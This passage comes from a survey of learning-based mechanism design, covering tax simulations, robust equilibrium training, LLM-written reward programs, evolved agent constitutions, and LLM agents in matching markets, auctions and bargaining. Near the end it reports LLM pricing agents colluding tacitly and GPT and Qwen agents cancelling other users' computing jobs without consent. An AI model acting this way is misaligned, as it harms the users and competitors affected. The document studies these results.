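When the designer and the players learn at the same time, each has to adapt to the other's changing behavior. The two polluting firms of the previous section produce $2(12-\theta)/3$ in total at a tax of $\theta$, so a designer who wants to maximize tax revenue should set a tax of 6. But if the designer learns much faster than the firms, output seems fixed, and every increase in the tax seems to raise revenue. The designer therefore keeps raising the tax as long as the firms produce anything. The tax can settle only at 12, where output and revenue are both zero.

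The AI Economist reduces this problem by starting with a period of random taxes. Workers can see the current rates, so they learn to respond to many different schedules. When the designer later tries a new schedule, the workers already react roughly as they would after further training. Even so, the designer's score swung widely early in training.

The swings eventually died down, but a flat training curve doesn't show that the players are at an equilibrium. A worker who has learned to do nothing can have a flat curve even if it would be better off working. To check for an equilibrium, a researcher can freeze the rules and every player's strategy except one, retrain that player from scratch, and see how much more it earns. As with the searches for profitable lies in auctions, this gives only a lower bound on the gain from deviating. Zheng and colleagues report welfare, incomes and tax payments,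 but not this gain.

Even a true equilibrium may be only one of several. Suppose the village searches for the cheapest subsidy using simulated hunters who always start with a 50% chance of playing Stag. Any subsidy above 0.25 makes Stag the better action for them, so the search will settle just above 0.25. If real hunters start with a 10% chance, they need a subsidy above 0.65. Training the simulated hunters for longer would not reveal the mistake, because both hunters playing Stag is an equilibrium under the smaller subsidy.

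### Training against the worst response

Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, look for rules that work well whichever equilibrium the players reach. The designer solves

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\sigma\in X(\theta)}\;u_0(\theta,\sigma),$$

where $u_0$ is the designer's payoff and $X(\theta)$ is the set of coarse correlated equilibria under the rules $\theta$. Using $\varepsilon$-equilibria instead makes the set larger. It then also covers players whose payoffs differ slightly from the designer's estimates or who don't quite maximize them.

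A linear program can find the worst equilibrium if the payoff table is small enough to write down. Otherwise the problem is NP-hard in general, even for games with a short description. Siddharth Barman and Katrina Ligett showed that for some objectives, including total payoff, it is NP-hard to find a coarse correlated equilibrium that is any better than the worst one. The designer has the reverse problem of finding an equilibrium that is worse for the designer than the best one.

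Zhao and colleagues avoid this obstacle in smooth games, the class for which Roughgarden's method bounds the price of anarchy. Let $c_i$ be player $i$'s cost and $C$ the total cost. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for all strategies $x$ and $x^*$,

$$\sum_i c_i(x_i^*,x_{-i})\;\le\;\lambda\,C(x^*)+\mu\,C(x).$$

This limits the players' costs when each player switches alone from $x$ to their part of $x^*$. The price of anarchy is then at most $\rho=\lambda/(1-\mu)$.

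Let $D$ be the damage that the worst equilibrium does to the designer. Zhao and colleagues prove that an algorithm built on no-regret learning finds an $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium that does at least $D/\rho-\varepsilon$ of damage, where $\rho$ is a known factor. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $\rho$ and the numbers of players and actions. The proof also requires smoothness in a modified game where every player wants only to harm the designer. For road traffic with delays proportional to the number of cars, the algorithm finds at least 40% of the worst damage, minus $\varepsilon$.

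The version that Zhao and colleagues use in practice rewards each simulated player with

$$\frac{\lambda_i u_i-u_0}{1+\lambda_i},$$

which mixes the player's own payoff with harm to the designer. (Here $\lambda_i$ is a weight, unrelated to the $\lambda$ above.) During training, the program estimates how much each player could gain by deviating and adjusts $\lambda_i$ to keep this gain near the limit $\varepsilon$. The players thus hurt the designer as much as they can without giving up much themselves. In a two-player test game, raising $\varepsilon$ made the players sacrifice more and left the designer worse off, as intended. This version uses ordinary reinforcement learning because the no-regret part of the original algorithm is too slow for large games, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its results.

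Zhao and colleagues then trained tax policies in the AI Economist's simulation and tested them on workers with different values of $\eta$ or more random behaviour. The table shows equality times income. Values are comparable only within a column, because workers with different preferences earn different amounts under any tax.

| Tax policy | As in training ($\eta=0.23$) | $\eta=0.11$ | $\eta=0.19$ | $\eta=0.27$ | More random | Much more random |
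|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal rates | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| AI Economist | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Robust training | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

The AI Economist does well in most columns, but at $\eta=0.27$ it scores 123, which is lower than the score with no tax. Robust training raises this to 164, but the Saez formula scores 189. Zhao and colleagues say their method improves welfare by up to 15%. That figure matches the method's gain over no tax in the first column, where it scores slightly less than the Saez formula.

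Unfamiliar workers don't fully explain the failure at $\eta=0.27$. Zhao and colleagues also trained an AI Economist on workers with $\eta=0.27$, and it scored only 137 when tested on the same kind of worker. It could have scored 162 by setting every rate to zero. Two-level training can therefore settle on rules that are clearly worse than a simple alternative in its search space.

### Recommendations that players have a reason to follow

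A mediator can also learn by simulation. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) studies games in which the situation changes as people play and each player has private information, called a type. Players report their types to a mediator, a neural network called ReMBo, which publicly recommends a complete plan to each of them and makes no payments. It works like a route-planning app that asks drivers where they want to go and recommends a route to each.

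A player can cheat such a mediator in two ways. A driver can report a false destination to influence the other drivers' routes, then ignore the recommended route. Or the driver can report nothing and choose the best response to the plans the others receive. Training rewards the mediator for the players' total payoff and penalizes it for what they could gain by cheating in either way. These penalties reduce the incentive to cheat but may not eliminate it.

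Guresti and colleagues compared ReMBo with three standard methods that train players to maximize their total payoff. The tests included repeated versions of chicken and the stag hunt, a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers, and two route-choice games with 10 players. In chicken and the stag hunt, ReMBo usually achieved a somewhat lower total payoff but left players less to gain from cheating. In chicken, players could gain several times as much by lying under the standard methods as under ReMBo. In the driving games, ReMBo often achieved a higher total payoff as well, perhaps because its search for ways to cheat covered situations that the other methods rarely encountered.

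Guresti and colleagues directly measured how much players could gain by deviating. They calculated these gains exactly in the two small games. In the driving games, they used agents trained to deviate, so the true gains may be larger.

The mediator discourages players from opting out by telling the others to punish anyone who does. The punishment may hurt the punishers too, and the training gives them no reason to carry it out. Guresti and colleagues argue that this matters less if the players are programs that are hard to change during play.

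### Searching with less information or fewer trials

All these methods simulate players whose payoffs the designer knows, at least approximately. *Data-Driven Automated Mechanism Design using Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) considers a designer who can change the rules and observe the players' strategies, but not their payoffs. It builds on revealed preference theory, a way to infer what people want from what they choose. For example, if a shopper buys apples one day and pears another, and the two cost the same on both days, no strict preference between them explains both purchases.

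Snow and Krishnamurthy extend this idea to groups. They use a linear program to check whether there are any payoff functions for which the strategies that players used under different constraints maximize their total payoff. If no such functions exist, the designer calculates a "Pareto gap", which measures how far the observed behaviour is from passing the test.

The designer then searches for rules that minimize this gap. It changes all the adjustable numbers in the rules at once by small random amounts, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. Comparing the two gaps gives a rough estimate of the gap's slope from two trials, however many numbers there are. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that the search converges in probability to rules with the smallest gap.

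Passing the test shows that the observed behaviour would maximise the total payoff under some payoff functions, which may not be the real ones. The method also assumes that the players are already at a Nash equilibrium. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't check this, because they can't calculate what any player would gain by deviating.

When each trial takes a long time, the designer may need to choose trials more carefully. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the score of each untried rule, along with the uncertainty of that prediction, and the rule expected to be most informative is tried next. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park et al., 2026) uses this method to design contracts for Clean-up, a game in which five harvesters benefit if others clean. The designer can recruit up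 to five cleaners and pay them by taxing the harvesters.

The search tried only 20 contracts, each of which required training all the players. The best one had five cleaners and a 4% tax on the harvesters. The average harvester then earned 49.96, compared with 30.27 without cleaners. The cleaners earned 0.28, just above the minimum of zero they would accept, so a small error in the simulation could make them refuse the job.

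Molina Concha and colleagues checked that every player did well enough to take part, but they relied on training to find best responses and didn't separately measure whether a player could gain by changing strategy. Their contracts have only two adjustable numbers, and they don't report a comparison with a simpler search, such as trying 20 contracts at random.

### Reward programs written by language models

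The searches described so far adjust numbers in rules whose form a person has chosen. A language model can instead write the rules, as code or text. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) applies this to Overcooked, a game in which two simulated cooks prepare soup in a small kitchen. The team earns 20 points per soup, which gives the cooks little guidance early on because they rarely deliver one by chance. The language model writes programs that give each cook extra rewards for useful steps toward delivering a soup.

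In each of two rounds, the model wrote four programs, and Urgun and Gungor trained new cooks with each one. They ranked the programs only by the points for delivered soups, so that a program couldn't rank higher just by giving larger bonuses. The second round built on the results of the first. The table shows the average score of the best program in each round.

| Kitchen | Soup reward only | First round | Second round |
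|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains were largest where the cooks had to coordinate closely. But the baseline was easy to beat because it had no rewards for intermediate steps, so the comparison doesn't show that the language model writes better programs than a person would.

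Extra rewards can also change the game's equilibria. For example, a cook who earns a bonus for picking up plates might just keep picking up plates. The designer can avoid this by giving every situation in the game a score, with zero for the final one, and making each cook's bonus at every step equal to the change in that score. The bonuses then add up to the same total whatever the cooks do, so every equilibrium stays in place. Urgun and Gungor note that Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved a general version of this result for games with several players. The programs that a language model writes don't have to take this form, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the equilibria.

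Urgun and Gungor measured how strongly the cooks' actions depended on each other and how evenly the program divided its bonuses. These figures describe the cooks' behaviour but don't show whether either cook could earn more by changing strategy. That omission matters less here than in a tax system, because the cooks have no interests apart from the rewards the designer gives them, but it would matter if each cook belonged to a different owner.

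The programs might also work only in the kitchen where the search tested them. To address this, *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol write one program for several related scenarios, then used that program unchanged to train new teams in scenarios the model had not seen. Before submitting a program, the model could read the game's code, analyze recorded play and test drafts in up to two full training runs. In one kitchen, it found that the cooks never used the second pot. A revised program led them to use both, and average deliveries rose from nine to twelve.

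In two unseen kitchens, the final program raised scores by 58.2% and 52.5% over the game's built-in intermediate rewards, a harder baseline than the one in the earlier study. Urgun also ran tests in a combat game where a team of units fights a computer-controlled enemy. Two simpler searches in that game gave the language model only standard training statistics. The table shows how often the team won in the two unseen battles.

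| Source of the rewards | 10 units against 11 | 10 random units against 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the game | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% |
| Language model, feedback on the best program only | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Language model, fixed statistics on all programs | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% |

Most of the improvement came from using a language model at all. GARDEN's freer investigation raised the average by 5.7 points over the better of the simpler searches, but it needed 155 calls to the model instead of 18. Urgun ran each search only once, so luck could account for some of this difference. One of the battles counted as unseen had appeared in pilot experiments.

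These results show that a reward program can carry over to new maps and teams, but not that the trained players would cooperate with unfamiliar partners, since every player in a team learned under the same program. Urgun also didn't measure how much a player could gain by deviating.

### Written rules for language-model agents

If the players are language models, the rules can be plain instructions. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) searched for a "constitution", a short, prioritized list of rules, for six agents in a grid world. The agents belong to two teams that gather materials for separate building projects. They can also attack, steal and send messages. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so only two can survive all 40 turns.

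The score combines the progress of the projects $P$, the share of agents who survive $V$ and the frequency of conflict $K$:

$$S=\max(0,\;0.5P+0.3V-0.2K).$$

Since at most a third of the agents survive, the highest possible score is 0.6. A language model repeatedly rewrote the highest-scoring constitutions. The search kept three separate populations of constitutions, which occasionally exchanged their best ones. It ran for 30 rounds and tested each constitution in two simulations.

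| Constitution | Score | Project progress | Share of actions spent on messages and other social acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage rivals and hoard | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Found by the search | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The winning constitution tells agents to deposit useful materials immediately, gather whatever their team lacks most, and send messages only about large finds. Agents told to be helpful spent most of their turns announcing what they were doing. Specific rules saved those turns, and Kumar and colleagues suggest the rules also made agents predictable enough to coordinate without talking.

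The comparison with Claude is less fair than it looks. The prompt that Kumar and colleagues print describes the game but omits the formula for the score, although they say Claude knew the objective. The search received scores throughout. Its results also varied between runs. Three runs with a single population reached 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and two runs with three populations reached 0.530 and 0.577.

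Kumar and colleagues didn't measure whether an agent would gain by breaking the rules. This is a serious gap because the game's overseer compares agents with each other, so harming a rival can help an agent survive. The winning constitution forbids aggression except in response to an attack, and the agents complied because their instructions required it. A direct test would give one agent the sabotage rules, leave the other five with the winning constitution, and compare how often the saboteur survives.

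The same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrote the constitutions and played all six agents. Kumar and colleagues leave tests in other environments to future work and report none with other models as players, so the rules may be suited to how this one model behaves.

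## How people and language-model agents respond to designed rules

Every method so far depends on a prediction that players will reach an equilibrium, reduce their learning regret, or bid honestly when honesty is their best strategy. These predictions often fail in experiments with people and language models, for three main reasons.

Suppose Anna hunts hares even though the village wants her to hunt the stag. She may misunderstand the rules and think catching a stag takes three hunters. She may have a different objective, such as never coming home with less than Beth, which hunting hares guarantees. Or she may understand the game, want the highest payoff and expect Beth to hunt hares, in which case both may be correctly playing a bad equilibrium.

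Explaining the rules more clearly would fix only misunderstandings. An experimenter can test for a misunderstanding by rewording the rules without changing the game, and for a bad equilibrium by checking whether any player would have earned more by changing strategy alone. Objectives are harder to observe in people, although an experimenter can ask them which rules they prefer.

### Rules that people voted for

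In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster and colleagues (2022) trained a designer to win votes. Four people play ten rounds of the investment game that Balaguer and colleagues also used. A common fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule then divides it among the players. One player receives 10 coins per round, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10.

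In a first experiment, Koster and colleagues compared three rules. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule pays players in proportion to the number of coins they gave, and the liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they gave. The table shows what each player would receive if three of the four players had 2 coins each and everyone gave all their coins.

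| Rule | Player with 10 coins | Each player with 2 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Libertarian | 16 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Under the libertarian rule, players get back 1.6 coins for each coin they give, so giving everything is the dominant strategy. Under the strict egalitarian rule, selfish players give nothing. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, if the others give everything, the richer player does best by keeping all 10 coins. The others then get 3.2 coins each, as they would under the libertarian rule. A designer who expected this equilibrium would choose the libertarian rule, because it makes the richer player better off and nobody worse off.

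When everyone had 10 coins, people behaved much as the theory predicts. According to the review *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), contributions fell steeply under equal shares, while people quickly learned to give everything under the libertarian rule.

To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues collected data on how people played under existing rules and trained neural networks to imitate the players' contributions and votes. They then used reinforcement learning to train a designer network to win as many votes as possible from these simulated players. New groups of people played one game under the learned rule and one under a rival rule, then voted for the rule they preferred.

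The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it withheld money from players who gave only a small share of their coins, which gave them a reason to contribute at least half. It won more votes than a range of rules the researchers had devised, and more than the choices of people who acted as the designer. When everyone had 10 coins, it also beat the libertarian rule by rewarding contributions even more strongly, which may have helped people learn sooner that giving paid off.

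Self-interest could explain the votes even if people don't value fairness for its own sake. Three of the four players had no more coins than the fourth, and usually fewer, so most would be expected to vote to share the richer player's contribution. The contributions are harder to interpret. If richer players gave more than was profitable, they may have cared about the others, or they may not have realized that they would earn more by keeping their coins. Participants received instructions about the game but had to learn each redistribution rule from experience, so the experiment can't determine whether they had a different objective or misunderstood the rule.

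A majority vote also does not measure how badly a rule treats the minority. People who know a designer will learn from their behaviour could play strategically to influence the rule it chooses.

### Later trials with people

A designer who models people by imitation needs to predict how they will respond to a new rule, but the data come from people who played under old ones. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this circular problem as a paradox. An imitation model may also fail to predict a jump between equilibria. For example, data from a town where few people own telephones are little help in predicting what happens once most people do.

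A follow-up method, HCMD-zero, addresses this by alternating between people and simulation. It starts with a random redistribution rule, lets people play under it twice and vote, and trains simulated players on the results. The designer then learns a rule that these players prefer, and a new group of people tries it. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. The researchers didn't have to choose rival rules for training, but they needed new participants for every round.

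The investment-game rule that Balaguer and colleagues trained on simulated learners also worked with real groups, so simulated players don't always need to imitate people. An early version of the AI Economist work also tested its learned taxes on people, with results that Tacchetti and colleagues call "somewhat equivocal". The tax game gives people many more ways to differ from the simulated workers, because it involves moving, building and trading, while the investment game has one decision per round.

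Designers can also change whom people interact with. The review describes one study in which a simple program joined a network of people deciding whether to cooperate with their neighbours, and overall cooperation rose. In another, a program that recommended cutting ties with uncooperative partners had a similar effect.

### Language models in matching markets

Auctions and matching markets provide a clearer test of whether players understand the rules, because some of them make honesty weakly dominant. In deferred acceptance, for example, each applicant applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicant. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and a school can drop the applicant it has kept if one with higher priority applies. Applicants can never gain by misreporting their preferences, but in one experiment only about half of participants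 reported them honestly.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, gave the same task to GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five applicants and five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences. They ran each combination of five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries) 100 times.

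Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of runs in every combination. A match is stable if no applicant and school would both rather have each other than what they got. When the agents negotiated freely with randomly assigned partners for up to 30 rounds, no combination produced a stable match in more than 60% of runs. Letting applicants choose whom to talk to worked better, and in some cases almost every run ended in a stable match, but the results varied widely.

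The table compares how often people and language models reported their preferences honestly. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance gives some applicants better places than standard deferred acceptance, but applicants can sometimes get a better place by lying about their preferences. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order. In top trading cycles, applicants point to their favourite school, schools point to their highest-priority applicant, and every applicant on a closed loop gets the school they point to.

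| Procedure | Is honesty always best? | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | about 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 56–96% | mostly 70–90% (Gemini) |

The first two rows are the most comparable, because Hoshino and colleagues used the instructions and two sets of preferences from the human experiment. People were more honest under the procedure where lying can benefit a participant, whereas the models were more honest under the one where it can't.

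Lying never helps under top trading cycles, so the lower honesty there can't be due to the incentives and is more likely due to a misunderstanding. Under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, too, agents who lied often got a worse place. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misread these more complex rules or reasoned too elaborately about them. Averaged over all procedures, honesty was 58% when the prompt described a job market and 62% when it described schools or nurseries, although the games were otherwise identical.

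Under the Boston mechanism, where schools accept applicants immediately and permanently, many agents lied and often got better places as a result. The problem here lies with the rules, because the agents understood them well enough to exploit them.

The models' honesty may depend partly on training on text about these procedures. Some agents named the procedure or its dominant strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers could use this by publishing explanations of their rules for future models to learn from. The results may not carry over to an auction newly designed by a neural network, because no textbook describes it.

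### The same auction in different words

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether language models make better choices when the rules are easier to understand. They used four older models that still make enough mistakes to study. Three copies of a model bid in a second-price auction, each with a private value between \$0 and \$49. In a second version, the price rose steadily and each bidder only decided whether to stay in or leave. The last remaining bidder won and paid the price at which the previous one dropped out, so both versions have the same outcome when everyone plays their best strategy.

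| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −\$0.50 | −\$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −\$1.60 | −\$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −\$3.30 | −\$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −\$5.30 | −\$0.30 |

The rising price in an ascending auction makes the best strategy easier to see. If Anna's value is \$30 and the price is \$20, leaving earns her nothing, while staying can't lose her money as long as she leaves at \$30. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, she might think that bidding \$25 could earn her more than bidding \$30. To see that it can't, she has to compare the two bids for each possible bid from her rivals. The ascending auction has a stronger property than strategy-proofness, which Shengwu Li named obvious strategy-proofness. It requires that whenever a player could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of following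 it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

Short explanations also reduced mistakes. Telling bidders that their bid decides whether they win, but not what they pay, reduced the average error from \$3.20 to \$1.95. Adding a description of what happens if they win or lose reduced it to \$1.29. These improvements are statistically significant as planned comparisons but narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for all twenty prompts that Zhu and colleagues tested. In deferred acceptance, the share of wrongly ordered pairs of schools fell from 4.2% to 0.2% with an explanation that a rejection only sends an application to the next choice.

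This experiment is clearer evidence of misunderstanding than the others, because the wording changed while the incentives stayed fixed. The models' written plans also suggest misunderstanding. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in about two thirds of auctions, whether the winner paid the first, second or third price, though this makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. Telling a model to be risk-averse raised the average error to \$4.71, even though bidding one's true value is weakly dominant in a second-price auction regardless of attitude to risk.

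Asking bidders to think about what their opponents would do, which was the wrong question, raised their average error from \$3.16 to \$3.93. A designer also cannot judge a model's understanding from the plans it writes. When Zhu and colleagues told the models to consider the worst case, the share of plans mentioning it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. Bids improved after the helpful explanation about winning and paying, although none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its main point.

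### When more information reduces trade

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) kept the rules fixed and varied what ten recent models knew about each other. In their double auction, three buyers and three sellers each want to trade one item and submit a price at the same time. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of their two prices if the buyer offers at least what the seller asks.

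In one condition, everyone knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. In another, everyone knew the exact figures. The table shows the share of the maximum gains from trade that five of the models achieved in 30 markets.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
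| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auctions still paired the right buyers and sellers, but many pairs failed to agree on a price. With exact information, sellers run by every model asked for larger markups over their costs, and buyers run by nearly every model offered less. Erdogan and colleagues also tried six pairings of different models, and all six did worse with exact information.

The agents' instructions were to maximize their own gains, so a different objective probably doesn't explain the lost trades. Those losses could result from a bad equilibrium or from wrong guesses about the other side. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If the seller asks 75 and the buyer offers 45, they don't trade, but the buyer could earn 5 by offering 75, so this isn't an equilibrium. Both may understand the rules and have guessed wrong about each other. If the seller asks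 90 and the buyer offers 30, neither can gain by changing only its own price, so the failure to trade is an equilibrium. Distinguishing these cases requires the submitted prices, not just the total gains.

A bargaining game in the same study more clearly shows agents playing a bad equilibrium correctly. One agent offers a price, and the other accepts or rejects it. If both know the exact value and cost, the equilibrium gives the proposer nearly all the gains, because the responder gains nothing by refusing. With that information, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when they responded. When the agents knew only that a profitable price existed, the shares were 68.8% and 27.4%. Since the agents already understand the procedure, a designer who wants an even split would have to change it.

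Allowing six messages does not change the equilibrium, because the agent who starts also makes the last offer. Grok 4.7 played close to this equilibrium, with sellers taking 98.7% when they started. Claude Opus 5.5 departed further from it, and its agreements scored 0.92 on a scale from 0 (one side takes everything) to 1 (an even split). A designer who values balance would prefer Opus 5.5's behaviour.

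More information can also help. When agents bargained over ten kinds of goods instead of two, good trades were harder to find, so nine of the ten models achieved more with exact values than with rankings. A designer should therefore test how much information to disclose, using the particular models and market involved.

### High prices and low bids without an agreement

The incentive guarantees for auctions cover a single auction, but companies often bid against the same rivals every day. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1 and the winner pays their own bid. In a single auction, competition pushes the bids up to nearly 1. If the auction repeats, both could bid 0.1 and each win half the time, for an average profit of 0.45 per round. A bidder who bid 0.11 instead would earn 0.89 once, but if the rival then always bid 1, that bidder would lose the 0.45 average profit in every later round.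 Low bids can therefore be an equilibrium for patient bidders, even if they never communicate.

Tacchetti and colleagues describe simulations in which bidders learned by deep Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action. Collusive behaviour emerged more often in first-price than in second-price auctions. A first-price bidder gains most by beating the rival by the smallest possible amount, so after experimenting, both bidders can drift back to low bids. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions more competitive.

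In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found a similar problem with language models that set prices for competing sellers. The models reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude.

High prices alone don't prove that the agents are at a collusive equilibrium, since they may not have learned to undercut each other. An experimenter can test this by forcing one agent to undercut the other for a round. If the rival punishes the change and the undercutter ends up worse off, the high price is probably an equilibrium. If the undercutter ends up better off, the agents have missed a profitable move, and further training may restore competition.

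### Agents that share a resource

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (*Worse Together*, 2026) studied teams of agents that each serve a different user but draw on the same resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that handles everyone's requests, in 77 scenarios across four settings.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run jobs overnight, but the shared computing budget covers only some of the jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents who could message each other completed jobs worth 30% of the achievable value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Without messages, they completed 7%. Larger teams often did worse because fewer of their agents did anything. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in the smallest teams to 10% in the largest.

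Paliskara and colleagues measured group results but did not test whether an agent could gain by changing strategy, so the evidence doesn't establish that this apparent tragedy of the commons is a bad equilibrium. An agent that never submits a job leaves its own user with nothing, so it could probably do better by submitting one.

In a clinic task, agents had to find urgent patients a same-day appointment by moving routine ones, but many offered a later date or other advice instead. Clearer instructions about priorities and follow-through raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The improvement shows that the agents could do the task but had misjudged what the clinic wanted.

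Agents placing group orders for several people often checked out before reading a message about someone's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request. A plain retry fixed 45.5% of them, while blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1%. In these cases, the agents needed information about the request before checkout, which new payoffs would not have provided.

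Different objectives also affected the results. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value, so a designer who measured only the total would reward behaviour that the affected users would object to.

Identical agents can also fail because they all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could complete eight of their requests. Giving the agents in a group different random numbers instead of the same one markedly improved the results for Sol and Gemini models, although the overall share choosing each service barely changed. Like a mediator's private recommendations, private numbers can help identical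 agents make different choices.

### Whether more capable models will fit the theory better

Better models seem to misunderstand rules less often. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Depending on the model, 12% to 55% of their plans relied mainly on a formal argument that honest bidding is weakly dominant, compared with at most 1.2% for the older models. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini made this argument, they bid exactly their value.

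But a capable model can also solve the wrong problem. Sonnet 5 bid honestly under the standard description of the second-price auction. Under an accurate rewording that described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, its average error rose to \$8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, where each of three bidders should bid two thirds of their value. With an average value of \$24.50, that means bidding about \$8.20 too little, which accounts for most of the error.

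A model can understand the rules without adopting the designer's objective or leaving a bad equilibrium. Understanding them may even help it find a collusive price, much as the models in Hoshino and colleagues' study found profitable lies under the Boston mechanism. In a trading game with two kinds of goods, Erdogan and colleagues found that exact information reduced the total gains of Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 used the extra detail to make more counteroffers that increased their own share while reducing the total.

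The case for relying on better models is therefore strongest when the rules give each player a dominant action, and much weaker when the result depends on what the players expect of each other. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, makes a related argument about agents competing for limited resources such as charging slots. More sophisticated agents form opposing groups that can overload a scarce resource, but they cause almost no overload when the resource is plentiful. Johnson concludes that whether sophistication helps depends on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents, which a designer can calculate before deploying the agents.
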